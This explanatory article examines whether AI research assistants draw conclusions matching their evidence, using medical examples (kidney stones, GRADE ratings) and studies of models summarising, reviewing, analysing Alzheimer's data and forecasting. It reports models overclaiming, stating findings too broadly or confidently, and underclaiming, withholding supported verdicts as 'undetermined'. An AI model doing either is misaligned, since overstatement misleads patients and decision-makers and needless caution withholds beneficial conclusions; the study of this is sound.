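# Getting AI research assistants to draw conclusions the evidence supports

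## What it means for a conclusion to match its evidence

An AI research assistant is a language-model system that searches scientific literature, analyses data, or does both, and then reports a conclusion. *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of the field by Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), lists OpenAI's and Google's Deep Research, Perplexity and Elicit among the commercial assistants. A conclusion matches its evidence when it is as strong and as broad as the studies behind it allow. An assistant overclaims when it states a conclusion more strongly or more broadly than the evidence supports, and underclaims when it withholds or weakens a conclusion that the evidence does support.

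### One question, three answers

In an invented case, a health service asks an assistant whether a cheap daily tablet keeps kidney stones from coming back. The assistant finds six well-run trials covering 3,400 adults who had already had one stone, and none of the trials enrolled children. Each trial randomly assigned people to the tablet or a dummy pill and followed them for three years. Of every 1,000 people, 300 on the dummy pill and 240 on the tablet had another stone, a difference of 60 fewer with a 95% confidence interval from 90 fewer to 30 fewer. The researchers also counted operations to remove stones. There were 40 per 1,000 people on the dummy pill and 35 on the tablet, with an interval for the difference from 18 fewer to 8 more.

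The assistant could write any of these:

- "The tablet prevents kidney stones and spares patients surgery."
- "Some studies suggest the tablet may help certain patients, but the evidence is limited and more research is needed."
- "In adults who have had a kidney stone, the tablet reduces the number who get another within three years, by about 60 in 1,000 (plausibly 30 to 90). The trials leave open whether it reduces operations, and none included children."

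The sentence about surgery claims more than the evidence supports. The interval for operations includes an increase as well as a decrease. "Patients" includes children and people who have never had a stone, and "prevents" is too strong when 240 in 1,000 people taking the tablet still got one.

The hedged sentence claims less than the evidence supports. Every value in the interval for new stones is a reduction, and six good trials with 3,400 people are not "limited" evidence on that point. "Certain patients" suggests a subgroup that nobody identified. But the sentence is harder to fault than the overstated claim about surgery because no word in it is plainly false.

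A report's verdict is its answer to its question, and it can be supported, contradicted or undetermined. Each claim gets its own verdict, so one report may need several. Here the evidence supports the claim that the tablet reduces new stones in adults, but the claim about operations is undetermined. An undetermined verdict differs from a finding of no important effect, which is a definite and useful answer. For example, if the interval for operations had run from 2 fewer to 2 more per 1,000, and the health service cared only about differences of 5 or more, the trials would have contradicted the claim that the tablet spares a worthwhile number of people surgery.

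Whether a conclusion matches its evidence depends largely on the confidence interval, the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. *Fundamental Statistics*, an open textbook appendix, gives the technical definition: if researchers repeated the same study endlessly, 95% of the 95% confidence intervals would contain the true effect. In practice, people read the interval as the range within which the true effect plausibly lies, which is how *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes it.

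The same data can support one claim more firmly than another, so a verdict on the evidence means little unless the claim is exact. In trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia caught outside hospital, the drugs led to 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. The whole interval supports the claim that corticosteroids reduce deaths. The claim that they prevent at least 10 deaths per 1,000 is less certain, because the interval includes reductions as small as 6. If the threshold is 5 deaths per 1,000, the whole interval is above it.

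A confidence interval accounts only for chance. If badly run trials are all biased in the same direction, pooling them gives a narrow interval around a wrong number. Cochrane, which publishes the best-known reviews of health evidence, warned its reviewers in an earlier edition of its handbook that conclusions should be weaker when the studies that agree are all flawed than when they are rigorous.

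### From question to verdict

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes such a system formally. The system holds a research state *s*, which contains its current plan, the evidence gathered so far and its working notes. At each step it picks one of five actions: plan, search, read, analyse or synthesise. It then adds the output *o* of that action *a* to the state, so that *s*ₜ = *U*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ), where *U* is the updating rule. After the last step, it writes the report from the final state, so a study that never entered the state cannot affect the conclusion. Kong and colleagues make the same point about literature reviews, where a missed competing method or a misattributed result carries over unnoticed into everything that follows.

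An assistant settles most of a conclusion's strength before it reaches the last sentence of the report and chooses between "reduces" and "may reduce". In the kidney stone case, it could drop the word "adults" while planning and end with a claim about everyone. It could stop searching after two small trials, get a much wider interval, and honestly report that the question is open. While reading, it could copy an enthusiastic phrase from an abstract. During the analysis, it must decide how large a difference has to be to count.

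In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, the OPPO AI Agent Team (2025) sorted the failures in about 1,000 automated reports and concluded that the systems understood their tasks well enough but struggled to integrate evidence, verify it and maintain a plan.

Some developers now build in a check on the evidence before the assistant answers. Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026), in *MuninAI*, describe an assistant that answers from a research group's own collection of papers. Its search and reading tools tag what they return as "resolved", "not_found" or "thin_evidence". The tags are only advisory, so the language model can answer regardless. The researchers tested the assistant by removing the paper that held the answer to each question. With each of two underlying models, it then declined about nine in ten of the questions it had previously got right. With a third, it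 declined about eight in ten. The assistant usually declined when it should, but a user would have no easy way to spot the times it didn't.

### How reviewers rate a body of evidence

Medicine has the most developed methods for deciding how strong a conclusion a set of studies can support, and much of the testing of AI research assistants borrows from them. The basic method is the systematic review. The *Introduction* to Cochrane's handbook (Chandler, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) defines it as an attempt to collate all the empirical evidence that fits criteria fixed in advance, to answer a specific question. Reviewers search for every eligible study, assess how far each can be trusted, and combine the findings, often statistically through meta-analysis. For the tablet, they would write down "randomised trials in adults with a previous stone" before looking at any results.

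Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, built a test of more than 9,000 questions from Cochrane's systematic reviews. They turned each review's stated objectives into a question and used its conclusions as the reference answer. This is reasonable because experts wrote the conclusions after appraising the studies, and most conclusions stay stable when Cochrane updates the reviews. But experts also sometimes claim too much or too little. *Beyond statistical significance*, a study of 2,337 Cochrane reviews, reports 139 cases in which reviewers stressed a meaningful difference although the result was statistically nonsignificant, which roughly means that the confidence interval included the possibility of no difference. In about a quarter of those cases, they claimed a benefit or harm without mentioning the statistical uncertainty. Other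 reviewers seem to have overlooked differences that could matter.

Cochrane reviewers use a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of evidence at one of four levels. In the table, the meaning of each level comes from *Patient Education and Self‐Management in Adults With Temporomandibular Disorders*, a review of treatments for jaw disorders. The wording and the blood pressure example come from *GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2020). The other examples come from the handbook chapter *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024).

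| Certainty | The true effect | Wording | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | lies close to the estimate | "reduces" | Compression stockings on long flights cut symptomless leg clots from 10 to 1 per 1,000 low-risk travellers |
| Moderate | is probably close, but may differ substantially | "probably reduces" | Probiotics for under-fives on antibiotics: 8.9% get diarrhoea, against 22.3% without |
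| Low | may differ substantially | "may reduce" | The same treatment in older children: 9% against 11.2%, with an interval from 5.9% to 13.6% |
| Very low | probably differs substantially | "the evidence is very uncertain" | Coenzyme Q10, a food supplement, for blood pressure |

Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Evidence from studies without random assignment starts at low, because the people who chose a treatment may differ from those who did not. Reviewers then look for five problems, and a serious one usually costs a level:

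- Risk of bias: flaws in how researchers ran the studies. In the one trial behind a comparison of surgery with other care for slipped discs, the surgeon rated the outcomes, knowing who had had the operation.
- Inconsistency: results that differ widely for no known reason.
- Indirectness: studies of a somewhat different question, such as trials mostly in people with diabetes when the question concerns everyone with heart disease.
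- Imprecision: too few people or events, and so a wide interval, like the one for operations in the kidney stone case.
- Publication bias: signs that unfavourable studies never appeared. Fourteen trials of flavonoids for haemorrhoids showed large benefits, but they had only 1,432 patients between them and sponsors were heavily involved in most.

Certainty ratings can also go up. Studies without random assignment found that bicycle helmets cut the odds of head injury by about 70%, and Schünemann and colleagues consider that effect large enough for moderate certainty. Such studies can also contradict a claim. Doctors suspected that metformin, a diabetes drug, caused lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, because a related drug did. Very large observational studies found no association, even though worried doctors would, if anything, have over-reported cases. Schünemann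 and colleagues think this might justify moderate or even high certainty that metformin doesn't cause lactic acidosis at usual doses.

A conclusion needs to include both the size of the effect and the certainty of the evidence. Santesso and colleagues give an example in which waiving fees for cataract surgery nearly doubled the number of people who had the operation, but the evidence was of low certainty. A reviewer who reports the increase without the rating overclaims, even if every number is correct. Santesso and colleagues also list phrases that confuse readers, including "insufficient evidence" and "no evidence to support". Neither phrase makes clear whether researchers looked and found nothing or hardly looked at all.

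### What "uncertain" can mean

An assistant that calls a question uncertain may be describing three quite different situations.

The studies may be few or poor. The slipped-disc comparison, for example, rests on one badly measured trial. Further reading won't improve that evidence, so someone has to run a better trial.

Studies of the same question may disagree. Five trials with 897 children measured how long diarrhoea lasted with and without probiotics. It was 0.6 days shorter on average with probiotics, but the results varied so much that the average describes none of them well. Sometimes the disagreement has an explanation that removes the uncertainty. Surgery to clear a narrowed neck artery helps patients who have symptoms and a severe narrowing, provided the surgeon is good, and appears to harm patients with no symptoms and a slight narrowing. Calling these results "mixed" would claim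 too little, because the evidence supports a definite conclusion for each group.

The assistant may also not have looked hard enough. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, examined the step-by-step records of systems searching for facts on the web. On one set of 100 tasks, a system running on GPT-5-mini stopped before it had the necessary evidence in 75 tasks, while the same system running on MiroThinker did so in one. On another set of 100, the GPT-5-mini system relied on search-result snippets without opening the pages in 20 tasks. These are older models, another model (GPT-5) classified the errors, and finding a fact is easier than weighing a literature, so the counts are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. But both models had the same tasks, so the early stopping came from the model rather than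 from a lack of evidence to find.

Searching too little can produce false confidence as well as false doubt. In the same analysis, two systems that write long reports ignored conflicting sources or relied too heavily on one source, the first system in 10 of 100 tasks and the second in 23. A reader of those reports would have thought the sources agreed when they did not.

An assistant should call a question "undetermined" only when the studies are weak or conflicting. If it has only searched briefly, it should say that it hasn't finished and search for another hour, which takes far less work than a new trial. Munin's tags help a little because they distinguish "not_found" from "thin_evidence". But Munin searches one group's library first, and a paper missing from that library may well exist elsewhere.

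### Who pays for each error

Overclaiming hurts people when it leads them to get a treatment that doesn't help them or that harms them. Suppose an assistant summarizes the neck artery trials as "surgery prevents strokes". That is roughly right for patients with symptoms and a severe narrowing. But because the summary leaves out who was in the trials, patients with a slight narrowing and no symptoms would also face the operation, which appears to harm them.

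The people harmed by underclaiming are harder to see, because the harm is a benefit they never receive. As a rough estimate from the corticosteroid figures, if hospitals treat 10,000 comparable pneumonia patients without the drugs while waiting for a firmer verdict, the best estimate is 290 preventable deaths, with a plausible range of 60 to 520. Similarly, some patients go without metformin, a useful drug, because their doctors still fear lactic acidosis, a risk that very large studies failed to find.

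A cautious conclusion can do harm. Saying that "more research is needed" is in practice a decision to keep current care, under which some patients die. Incentives also favour hedging, because a bold claim that fails embarrasses whoever made it, while hardly anyone checks whether a vague claim should have been definite.

A mistaken "yes" may do harm for years, because treatments cost money and have side effects, operations cannot be undone, and doctors give up established habits slowly. When that is a risk, it is a good reason to require stronger evidence before calling a claim supported, and to set that standard before seeing the results. It does not justify vague wording once the evidence meets the standard. Decisiveness, meaning how often an assistant gives a definite verdict, is not a virtue in itself either. An assistant that answered "supported" to every claim would be completely decisive,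 but it would also recommend surgery for the patients with slight narrowings.

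## Whether current AI assistants conclude too much or too little

In most published measurements, language models conclude too much rather than too little. Models that summarise a single study tend to state its findings too broadly, and models that weigh several studies rarely answer "uncertain" when they should. People who use AI research assistants often have the opposite complaint, that the reports say only that "more research is needed". Work from late 2026, in which models analysed raw data or checked one claim at a time, gives this complaint more support. Some of those models held back conclusions that the evidence supported, while others with the same task claimed too much.

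### Summarising a single study

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the scientific texts behind them. Most of the texts were abstracts, 100 from medical journals and 100 from general science journals such as *Nature*. Some models also summarised 100 full medical articles. The researchers chose the first four models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2, in January 2024 and tested six newer ones in March 2025. All ten are old by late-2026 standards.

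Two coders marked the conclusion of each text as "generalised" if it had any of these features:

- It made a claim about a whole category without giving a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It put a result in the present tense ("lowers the risk") rather than the past ("lowered").
- It recommended a course of action, as in "should be considered".

The table gives the results for the medical abstracts. Eighty of them had no generalised conclusion, so a model could broaden their conclusions. The other 20 had one, so a model could narrow it.

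| Model | Broadened, of 80 | Narrowed, of 20 | Generalised summaries, of 100 | Same, when asked for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 2 | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 3 | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 3 | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | 5 | 41 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | 2 | 40 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 3 | 31 | 24 |

Every model broadened more abstracts than it narrowed, but the counts overstate the tendency to broaden because four times as many abstracts could be broadened as narrowed. LLaMA broadened 89% of the abstracts it could have broadened and narrowed 10% of those it could have narrowed, so it strongly tended to overclaim. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 18% and narrowed 15%, so it erred at about the same rate in both directions.

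Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies raised the odds of a generalised conclusion to 1.9 times those with a plain request (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only newer model that improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction may backfire, as telling someone not to think of a pink elephant does, but they did not test this. An instruction to work step by step made no significant difference. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%, but many chat apps don't offer that setting.

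Human experts did better. Specialists write short summaries of medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, and the researchers had three of the model families summarise the same articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries. But those specialists write for other specialists, and a university press office might have done no better than the models.

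The coders measured departures from the source text without checking whether the wider claims were true, so they were not quite measuring overclaiming. The best answer in the kidney stone case ("the tablet reduces the number who get another") would have counted as generalised because it is in the present tense. When DeepSeek changed "was associated" to "is associated" in a summary about weight-loss surgery and cancer, readers lost almost no information.

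Other changes were real overclaims. In one trial, young people with type 2 diabetes who took either of two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide had better blood sugar control over 26 weeks than those on a placebo. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out the doses and the 26-week period, and added a claim about safety that was not in the trial's stated conclusion. Since the coding does not separate the two kinds of change, the share of seriously misleading summaries is probably well below the figures in the table.

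A later experiment suggests that models broaden claims partly because they interpret general statements more broadly than people do. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, studied generics, which are bare statements about whole categories, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". They asked 432 people and two models from 2025, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, to rate 18 scientific conclusions on five-point scales. Biomedical researchers rated how widely generics apply 0.48 points lower than laypeople did, while ChatGPT-5 rated it 0.25 points higher than laypeople and DeepSeek 0.53 points higher. ChatGPT-5 also rated generics one point more credible than laypeople did.

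The researchers then asked how best to report a statistically significant finding with a medium-sized effect. ChatGPT-5 chose "XYZ is an effective treatment" in 52% of its answers, compared with 6% of people. Most people (64%) chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", as did DeepSeek in 56% of its answers. Survey answers are only indirect evidence of how a model writes reports. But if a model interprets "statins reduce" as covering more patients than the scientist meant, it probably won't add the missing limits when it repeats the claim.

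### Weighing several studies

Reviewing is harder than summarising, because studies conflict and some deserve little trust. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, tested 24 models with 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. They gave each model the studies the reviewers had used, as full text or abstracts, so a poor search could not explain a wrong answer. For each question, the model had to compare an outcome between two treatments and pick "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data".

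DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, came first with 62.4% of answers right, and GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, got 60.4%. The models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower". They did worst on "uncertain effect", which even the better models rarely chose and often confused with "no difference".

None of the 24 models correctly answered a question about a trial in schools during the COVID-19 pandemic, which compared daily testing of pupils' and staff's contacts with ten days of isolation. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", based on an infection rate that was 0.96 times as high with daily testing (confidence interval 0.75 to 1.22). That interval runs from a quarter fewer infections to about a fifth more, which is much too wide to show that the policies are equivalent. The Cochrane reviewers called the effect uncertain for that reason and because many test results for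 staff were missing. DeepSeek V3 had also used figures for symptomatic infections, although the question was about all infections.

Telling the models how to be sceptical did not fix the problem. In a second round, the researchers asked each model to act as a Cochrane author, note each study's design and population, and grade its evidence. The five weakest models improved, but several of the strongest got worse, and DeepSeek V3's score fell by nearly 20%.

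The people who prepared the questions recorded "no difference" as the reference answer whenever the reviewers had written "no significant difference". Some of those results may have had wide intervals, so the reference answers may contain the same confusion as the models' answers. For example, two trials disagreed about whether drains prevent lymphocysts, pockets of fluid that can form after surgery. The reviewers pooled the trials and found no significant difference, so DeepSeek V3 lost the point for answering "uncertain effect". Whether the model was too cautious depends on how wide the pooled interval was.

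The fixed answers also hide differences in wording. Polzak and colleagues counted both "reduces" and "may reduce" as "lower", so a model could ignore the certainty of the evidence and still score full marks. Tests that grade written conclusions, such as Jung and colleagues' SciConBench, can catch that kind of overclaiming.

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) took a more direct approach. It used 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and replaced the correct option in each with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The five models tested were GPT-5, from August 2025, and four from 2024. GPT-4o chose the new option most often, in 38.2% of cases, and LLaMA-3-8B least often, in 15.6%. GPT-5 chose it in 19.2%.

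These low rates show that models have a strong tendency to choose a substantive option when one is offered, but they are much weaker evidence of overclaiming from thin or conflicting studies. The test deleted the right option without removing anything from the description of the patient. Choosing a wrong treatment was still an error, but the accurate answer would have been "none of these", and "insufficient information" was, strictly speaking, false.

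The same experiment contains a small sign of underclaiming. On the original questions, which included the right option, GPT-5 got 82.8% right and reported an average confidence of 80.9%. The other four models were overconfident, most of all Mistral-7B, which reported 98.7% confidence and got 49.8% right.

### Analysing data

The most informative test of current models is *NIBench* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, November 2026), which asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra to judge 36 claims from three published studies of Alzheimer's disease. The claims were about changes in memory and thinking over time, the build-up of the protein tau in the brain, and progression to dementia.

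The models received unfiltered tables from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, covering 5,029 people. For each claim, a model had to decide which people to include, which measurements to use and how to analyse them. It then reported whether the claim was supported, contradicted or undetermined, and gave the number it based that verdict on, the sample size and working code. Each model judged every claim three times, for a total of 108 judgments.

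To set the reference answers, experts looked at a reference analysis of each claim, including the size of the effect, its uncertainty, and how much the result changed under other reasonable choices of people, measurements and methods.

| Judgments, of 108 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the experts | 79 | 79 |
| Too certain: a definite verdict where the experts chose "undetermined" | 18 | 7 |
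| Too cautious: "undetermined" where the experts chose a definite verdict | 11 | 22 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 73%, but that score hides the main difference between them, which is the direction of their errors. Claude Opus 5.5 overclaimed in 17% of its judgments and underclaimed in 10%, while GPT-6 Astra overclaimed in 6% and underclaimed in 20%.

All 58 errors were about whether the evidence was strong enough for a verdict. Neither model called a claim supported when the experts called it contradicted, or the reverse. Calculation errors do not explain the disagreements. In every run, the code regenerated the numbers the model had reported and passed the researchers' checks for common data-handling mistakes.

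#### Eight cases of dementia

Amyloid and tau are two proteins that build up in Alzheimer's disease. One claim was that, in these data, among people with no memory or thinking problems at the start, those with signs of both proteins progressed to dementia faster than those with neither. Dementia developed in 6 of the 36 people with both (17%) and 2 of the 342 with neither (0.6%).

Eight cases are very few, and they leave the size of the difference wide open. In one run, GPT-6 Astra estimated a hazard ratio of 45, meaning that people with both proteins reached dementia at 45 times the rate of the others, with a confidence interval from 8.9 to 229.5. But every value in that interval is far above 1, the value for no difference. A rough calculation from the counts gives the same answer. If the proteins had no connection with dementia, at least six of the eight cases would land among those 36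 people about once in 80,000 tries. (This ignores differences in how long the project followed each person.)

Zhong and colleagues ran the analysis 16 ways, and all 16 supported the claim. They also redrew the participants at random 300 times (bootstrapping) to see how much the result depended on who was in the sample. The claim held in 98% of the repeats.

Claude Opus 5.5 answered "supported" in all three runs. It noted that the size of the effect was very imprecise but wrote that "the claim is only about direction, and the direction is not in doubt". GPT-6 Astra answered "undetermined" in all three, explaining that "precise risk magnitude and robust separation are not established by these few events". It was right about the magnitude, but the claim did not mention magnitude, and its own interval showed a clear separation. When the researchers asked about the claim without providing any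 data, both models answered "supported" every time, so GPT-6 Astra gave the correct answer without data but not after finding strong evidence for it.

#### A link that depends on who is in the sample

The second published example shows the opposite error. The claim was that people in these data whose tau builds up faster on brain scans also worsen faster on a clinical scale of dementia severity. The experts considered eight ways of choosing the sample, six of which left enough people to test. Five of those six gave a weak positive link, with a median coefficient of +0.10, where 0 means no link. When the researchers resampled the participants 2,000 times, only 68% of the repeats supported the claim, and 95% of the coefficients fell between −0.05 and +0.26. The experts called the claim undetermined.

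Claude Opus 5.5 called the claim supported in all three runs. In one run, it estimated a coefficient of +0.189, with a bootstrap interval from −0.009 to +0.367, which just includes zero. It attributed the negative end of the interval to measurement noise in a handful of people with only two scans. It also noted that 94% of the alternative analyses it tried were statistically significant.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because all the alternative analyses reused the same people. If a sample happens to include a few people who make the link look strong, almost any analysis of that sample will find a link. Agreement among the analyses shows that the choice of method matters little, but not how much the result might change with a different group of people, which is what the bootstrap interval estimates.

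GPT-6 Astra also got a tempting result, a coefficient of +0.131 with a *p*-value of 0.003, well below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. But it identified the standard test as unreliable when a few people have extreme values, and it found that the answer changed with the brain region and the mix of patients it used. It answered "undetermined" in all three runs, matching the experts through the same caution that had misled it on the dementia claim.

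#### How much weight these results can bear

The experts' answer to the tau claim is more open to dispute than their answer to the dementia claim. A result that holds in 68% of repeats favours a link, and a careful human author might write "probably". None of the three permitted verdicts means "probably", so Claude's "supported" is a milder error than the label "too certain" implies. A less strict panel might have accepted it. Such a panel would have counted fewer overclaims by Claude Opus 5.5 and more underclaims by GPT-6 Astra, but the difference between the models would remain because the same panel judged both. Simulated data would avoid the reliance on experts, because whoever creates the data knows whether an effect exists and can count false positives directly.

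The error counts also cover fewer independent cases than they seem to. In both examples the model gave the same answer three times, so one misjudged claim added three errors to its total. GPT-6 Astra's 22 overly cautious judgments could come from as few as eight claims, and Claude's 18 overly certain ones from as few as six. Even if every judgment were independent, Claude's split of 18 to 11 could easily arise by chance, while GPT-6 Astra's split of 22 to 7 would be unlikely to. GPT-6 Astra's lean towards caution is better established than Claude's lean towards certainty.

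The researchers also compared each model's answers with and without the data. The table shows how many of 36 judgments matched the experts.

| Topic | Claude Opus 5.5, no data | With data | GPT-6 Astra, no data | With data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and thinking | 12 | 23 | 18 | 18 |
| Tau build-up | 27 | 24 | 12 | 31 |
| Progression to dementia | 25 | 32 | 14 | 30 |

Without data, a model can only recall published findings or guess from the wording of the claim. Claude Opus 5.5 did well on tau without data, then slightly worse after analysing the data. GPT-6 Astra's overall score on memory and thinking did not change, because it improved on four claims and got worse on four others. A correct verdict is therefore poor evidence that the analysis behind it was sound, particularly when the finding is already well known.

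Results from two models and one much-studied group of participants can't establish how a whole family of models behaves. Both models also ran in the same agent software, and Zhong and colleagues caution that other setups could change the results. The evidence on OpenAI's models is mixed. GPT-6 Astra was too cautious with brain data, but the older ChatGPT-5 tended to choose the boldest wording for a single finding. Because models and tasks change, a buyer has to test the particular model on the particular kind of work.

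### Checking one claim at a time

The largest count of AI models concluding too little comes from older open models. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, published in November 2026, three models labeled about 2,000 scientific claims "Support", "Contradict" or "Not Enough Evidence". Qwen3 answered "Not Enough Evidence" for 289 (34%) of the 858 claims that the evidence supported. Llama 3.1 gave that answer for 24% of the supported claims and 40% of the contradicted ones.

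Mistral tended to conclude too much. It answered "Support" for 179 claims that lacked enough evidence, while Qwen3 did so for 35. Mistral also labelled 57 of the 152 contradicted claims as supported, and Qwen3 made that mistake only twice. As with the brain data, the models erred in different directions on the same claims.

The study also tested pairing each language model with a second type of model that judges whether one passage supports another. Whenever their verdicts differed, the combined system answered "Not Enough Evidence". This rule made all three systems underclaim more. With Qwen3, it corrected 11 wrong verdicts and overturned 133 right ones. Even with Mistral, the least cautious of the three, it corrected 77 and overturned 178.

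Investigations are a different kind of task because they aim to find the cause of a particular event. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026) tests whether models leave a case open when they should. In 41 of the cases, the official finding was that the cause was undetermined. A Gemini model named a cause in 17 of them, and the AI judge rated all 17 answers as overstated. The judge had been given the official finding, so its agreement with that finding is weaker evidence of overstatement. Across the whole set, Gemini named the right cause in 84% of cases, but only 9% of its answers were both right and free of overstatement. The overstatement rate depends on the judge, and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 rated 55% of Gemini's answers as overstated.

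The researchers also trained a model to show more restraint. Its rate of overstatement fell from 97% to 35%, and it still found the right cause about as often as before. But when it left a case open, it named the specific missing evidence only 32% of the time. In most of the other open cases, it described the gap in general terms. Users complain about similar answers, which tell a reader little even when "undetermined" is the right verdict, because they don't identify what is missing.

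### Forecasting

Forecasts are a cleaner test of confidence because researchers can compare them with what happened instead of relying on a panel of experts to judge who was right. The model states probabilities, and researchers can check its calibration, meaning whether things it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

The best evidence of underclaiming here comes from *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which describes a system that searches for news and averages ten forecasts of each event. The forecasts stayed too close to the middle. The researchers corrected this by moving each probability *p* away from 50% to a new value *q*, using

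log(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = √3 × log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

The correction changes a forecast of 70% to 81%, for example, and one of 30% to 19%. It improved the system's Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The largest gains came from forecasts between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%. In those ranges, the system had good reasons for its view but stated it too weakly.

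Averaging probably explains part of why the AI forecasts aren't extreme enough, since the average of several forecasts is less extreme than the most extreme one. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, make the same error. When the researchers applied the same kind of correction to their forecasts, the multiplier that helped most was 1.72, very close to √3.

Two studies do not show that AI models are generally too cautious when they forecast. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), the averaged probabilities that seven model versions gave for football results were not consistently too cautious or too confident. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested six models, and all six were overconfident when they predicted dates or answered yes-or-no questions about future science. On the yes-or-no questions they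 did about as well as guessing, so almost any confidence would have been too much. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

The most lopsided result comes from *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), in which a leading model estimated its chance of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. Its estimates averaged 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it produced 9. Predicting whether one can solve a problem is quite different from judging what a set of studies shows, but assistants make a similar prediction when they promise that a question can be answered.

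Poorly calibrated confidence can still be useful if it has resolution, meaning that it separates claims that prove true from those that prove false. When a conjecture the model solved was paired at random with one it failed to solve, the solved one had received the higher estimate about 71% of the time. In the football study, models picked the right result in 50% of the forecasts they were least confident about and 73% of those they were most confident about. A user should not take an assistant's "60% sure" at face value, but can reasonably start by checking the claims it is least sure of.

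## Fixing the standard of proof and the possible verdicts in advance

Before an AI research assistant starts work, someone has to decide exactly what the claim is, how large an effect must be to matter, and how strong the evidence must be (the standard of proof) for the claim to count as supported or contradicted. Otherwise the assistant decides these points after seeing the results, and many results meet one reasonable standard but not another.

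### A claim that can be judged

A claim is precise enough for a verdict when two careful people would agree on which results would support it and which would contradict it. "Does the tablet work for kidney stones?" is too vague because it leaves open for whom, compared with what, and what counts as working. A precise version could be: "In adults who have had a kidney stone, taking the tablet daily rather than a dummy pill reduces the number who have another stone within three years."

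That claim is about the direction of an effect. Adding "by at least 20 in every 1,000" makes it a claim about the effect's size, which needs stronger evidence. An assistant that confuses the two kinds of claim will misjudge good evidence, as GPT-6 Astra did with the dementia claim in the test by Zhong and colleagues.

A claim can also be precise but impossible to test with the available data. Suppose a clinic's records show fewer new stones among patients who took the tablet, but the clinic also told only those patients to drink more water. No analysis of the records can separate the two effects. *CONFIRM* (2026) describes a test for systems that analyse brain scans. Before running it, the researchers paired each question with a fixed analysis plan and fixed data, then checked that the plan and data could in principle determine the quantity they wanted. They also wrote 150 cases with flaws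 serious enough that the right response is to withhold the claim. A commissioner can likewise ask an assistant to state what it will estimate and why the data can reveal it.

### The smallest effect that matters

A large enough study can detect a difference too small to matter, so whoever commissions the work should state the smallest effect that would change a decision. For the tablet, that depends on how its price, side effects and inconvenience compare with the pain of a stone. Suppose the health service settles on 20 fewer people with new stones per 1,000. The interval from the trials, 30 to 90 fewer, is entirely above that threshold, so the evidence supports a worthwhile benefit. If the tablet had unpleasant side effects and the service wanted at least 50 fewer, the same interval would leave a worthwhile benefit undetermined.

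Reviewers often report results as risk ratios, meaning the risk with the treatment divided by the risk without it. A ratio of 0.80 means a fifth fewer cases. The table treats any ratio between 0.90 and 1.11 as unimportant. (The limits are mirror images, since 1 ÷ 0.90 = 1.11, so it makes no difference which of two treatments comes first in the comparison.)

| Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | "It reduces the risk" | "It reduces the risk by an important amount" |
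|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (0.72 to 0.89) | Supported | Supported |
| 0.85 (0.76 to 0.95) | Supported | Undetermined |
| 0.95 (0.92 to 0.98) | Supported | Contradicted |
| 0.99 (0.95 to 1.04) | Undetermined | Contradicted: no important difference |
| 0.85 (0.60 to 1.20) | Undetermined | Undetermined |

The verdict on the claim of an important reduction depends on whether the interval lies wholly below 0.90, wholly above it, or across it. The interval for the ratio of 0.99 lies wholly below 1.11, so it also rules out an important increase.

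The same relative margin can correspond to a large or small practical difference. A ratio of 0.90 means 30 fewer new stones per 1,000 people if the placebo rate is 300 per 1,000, but only 4 fewer operations if the rate is 40 per 1,000. It is usually safer to choose the margin in people per 1,000 and then calculate the ratio for the group in question.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

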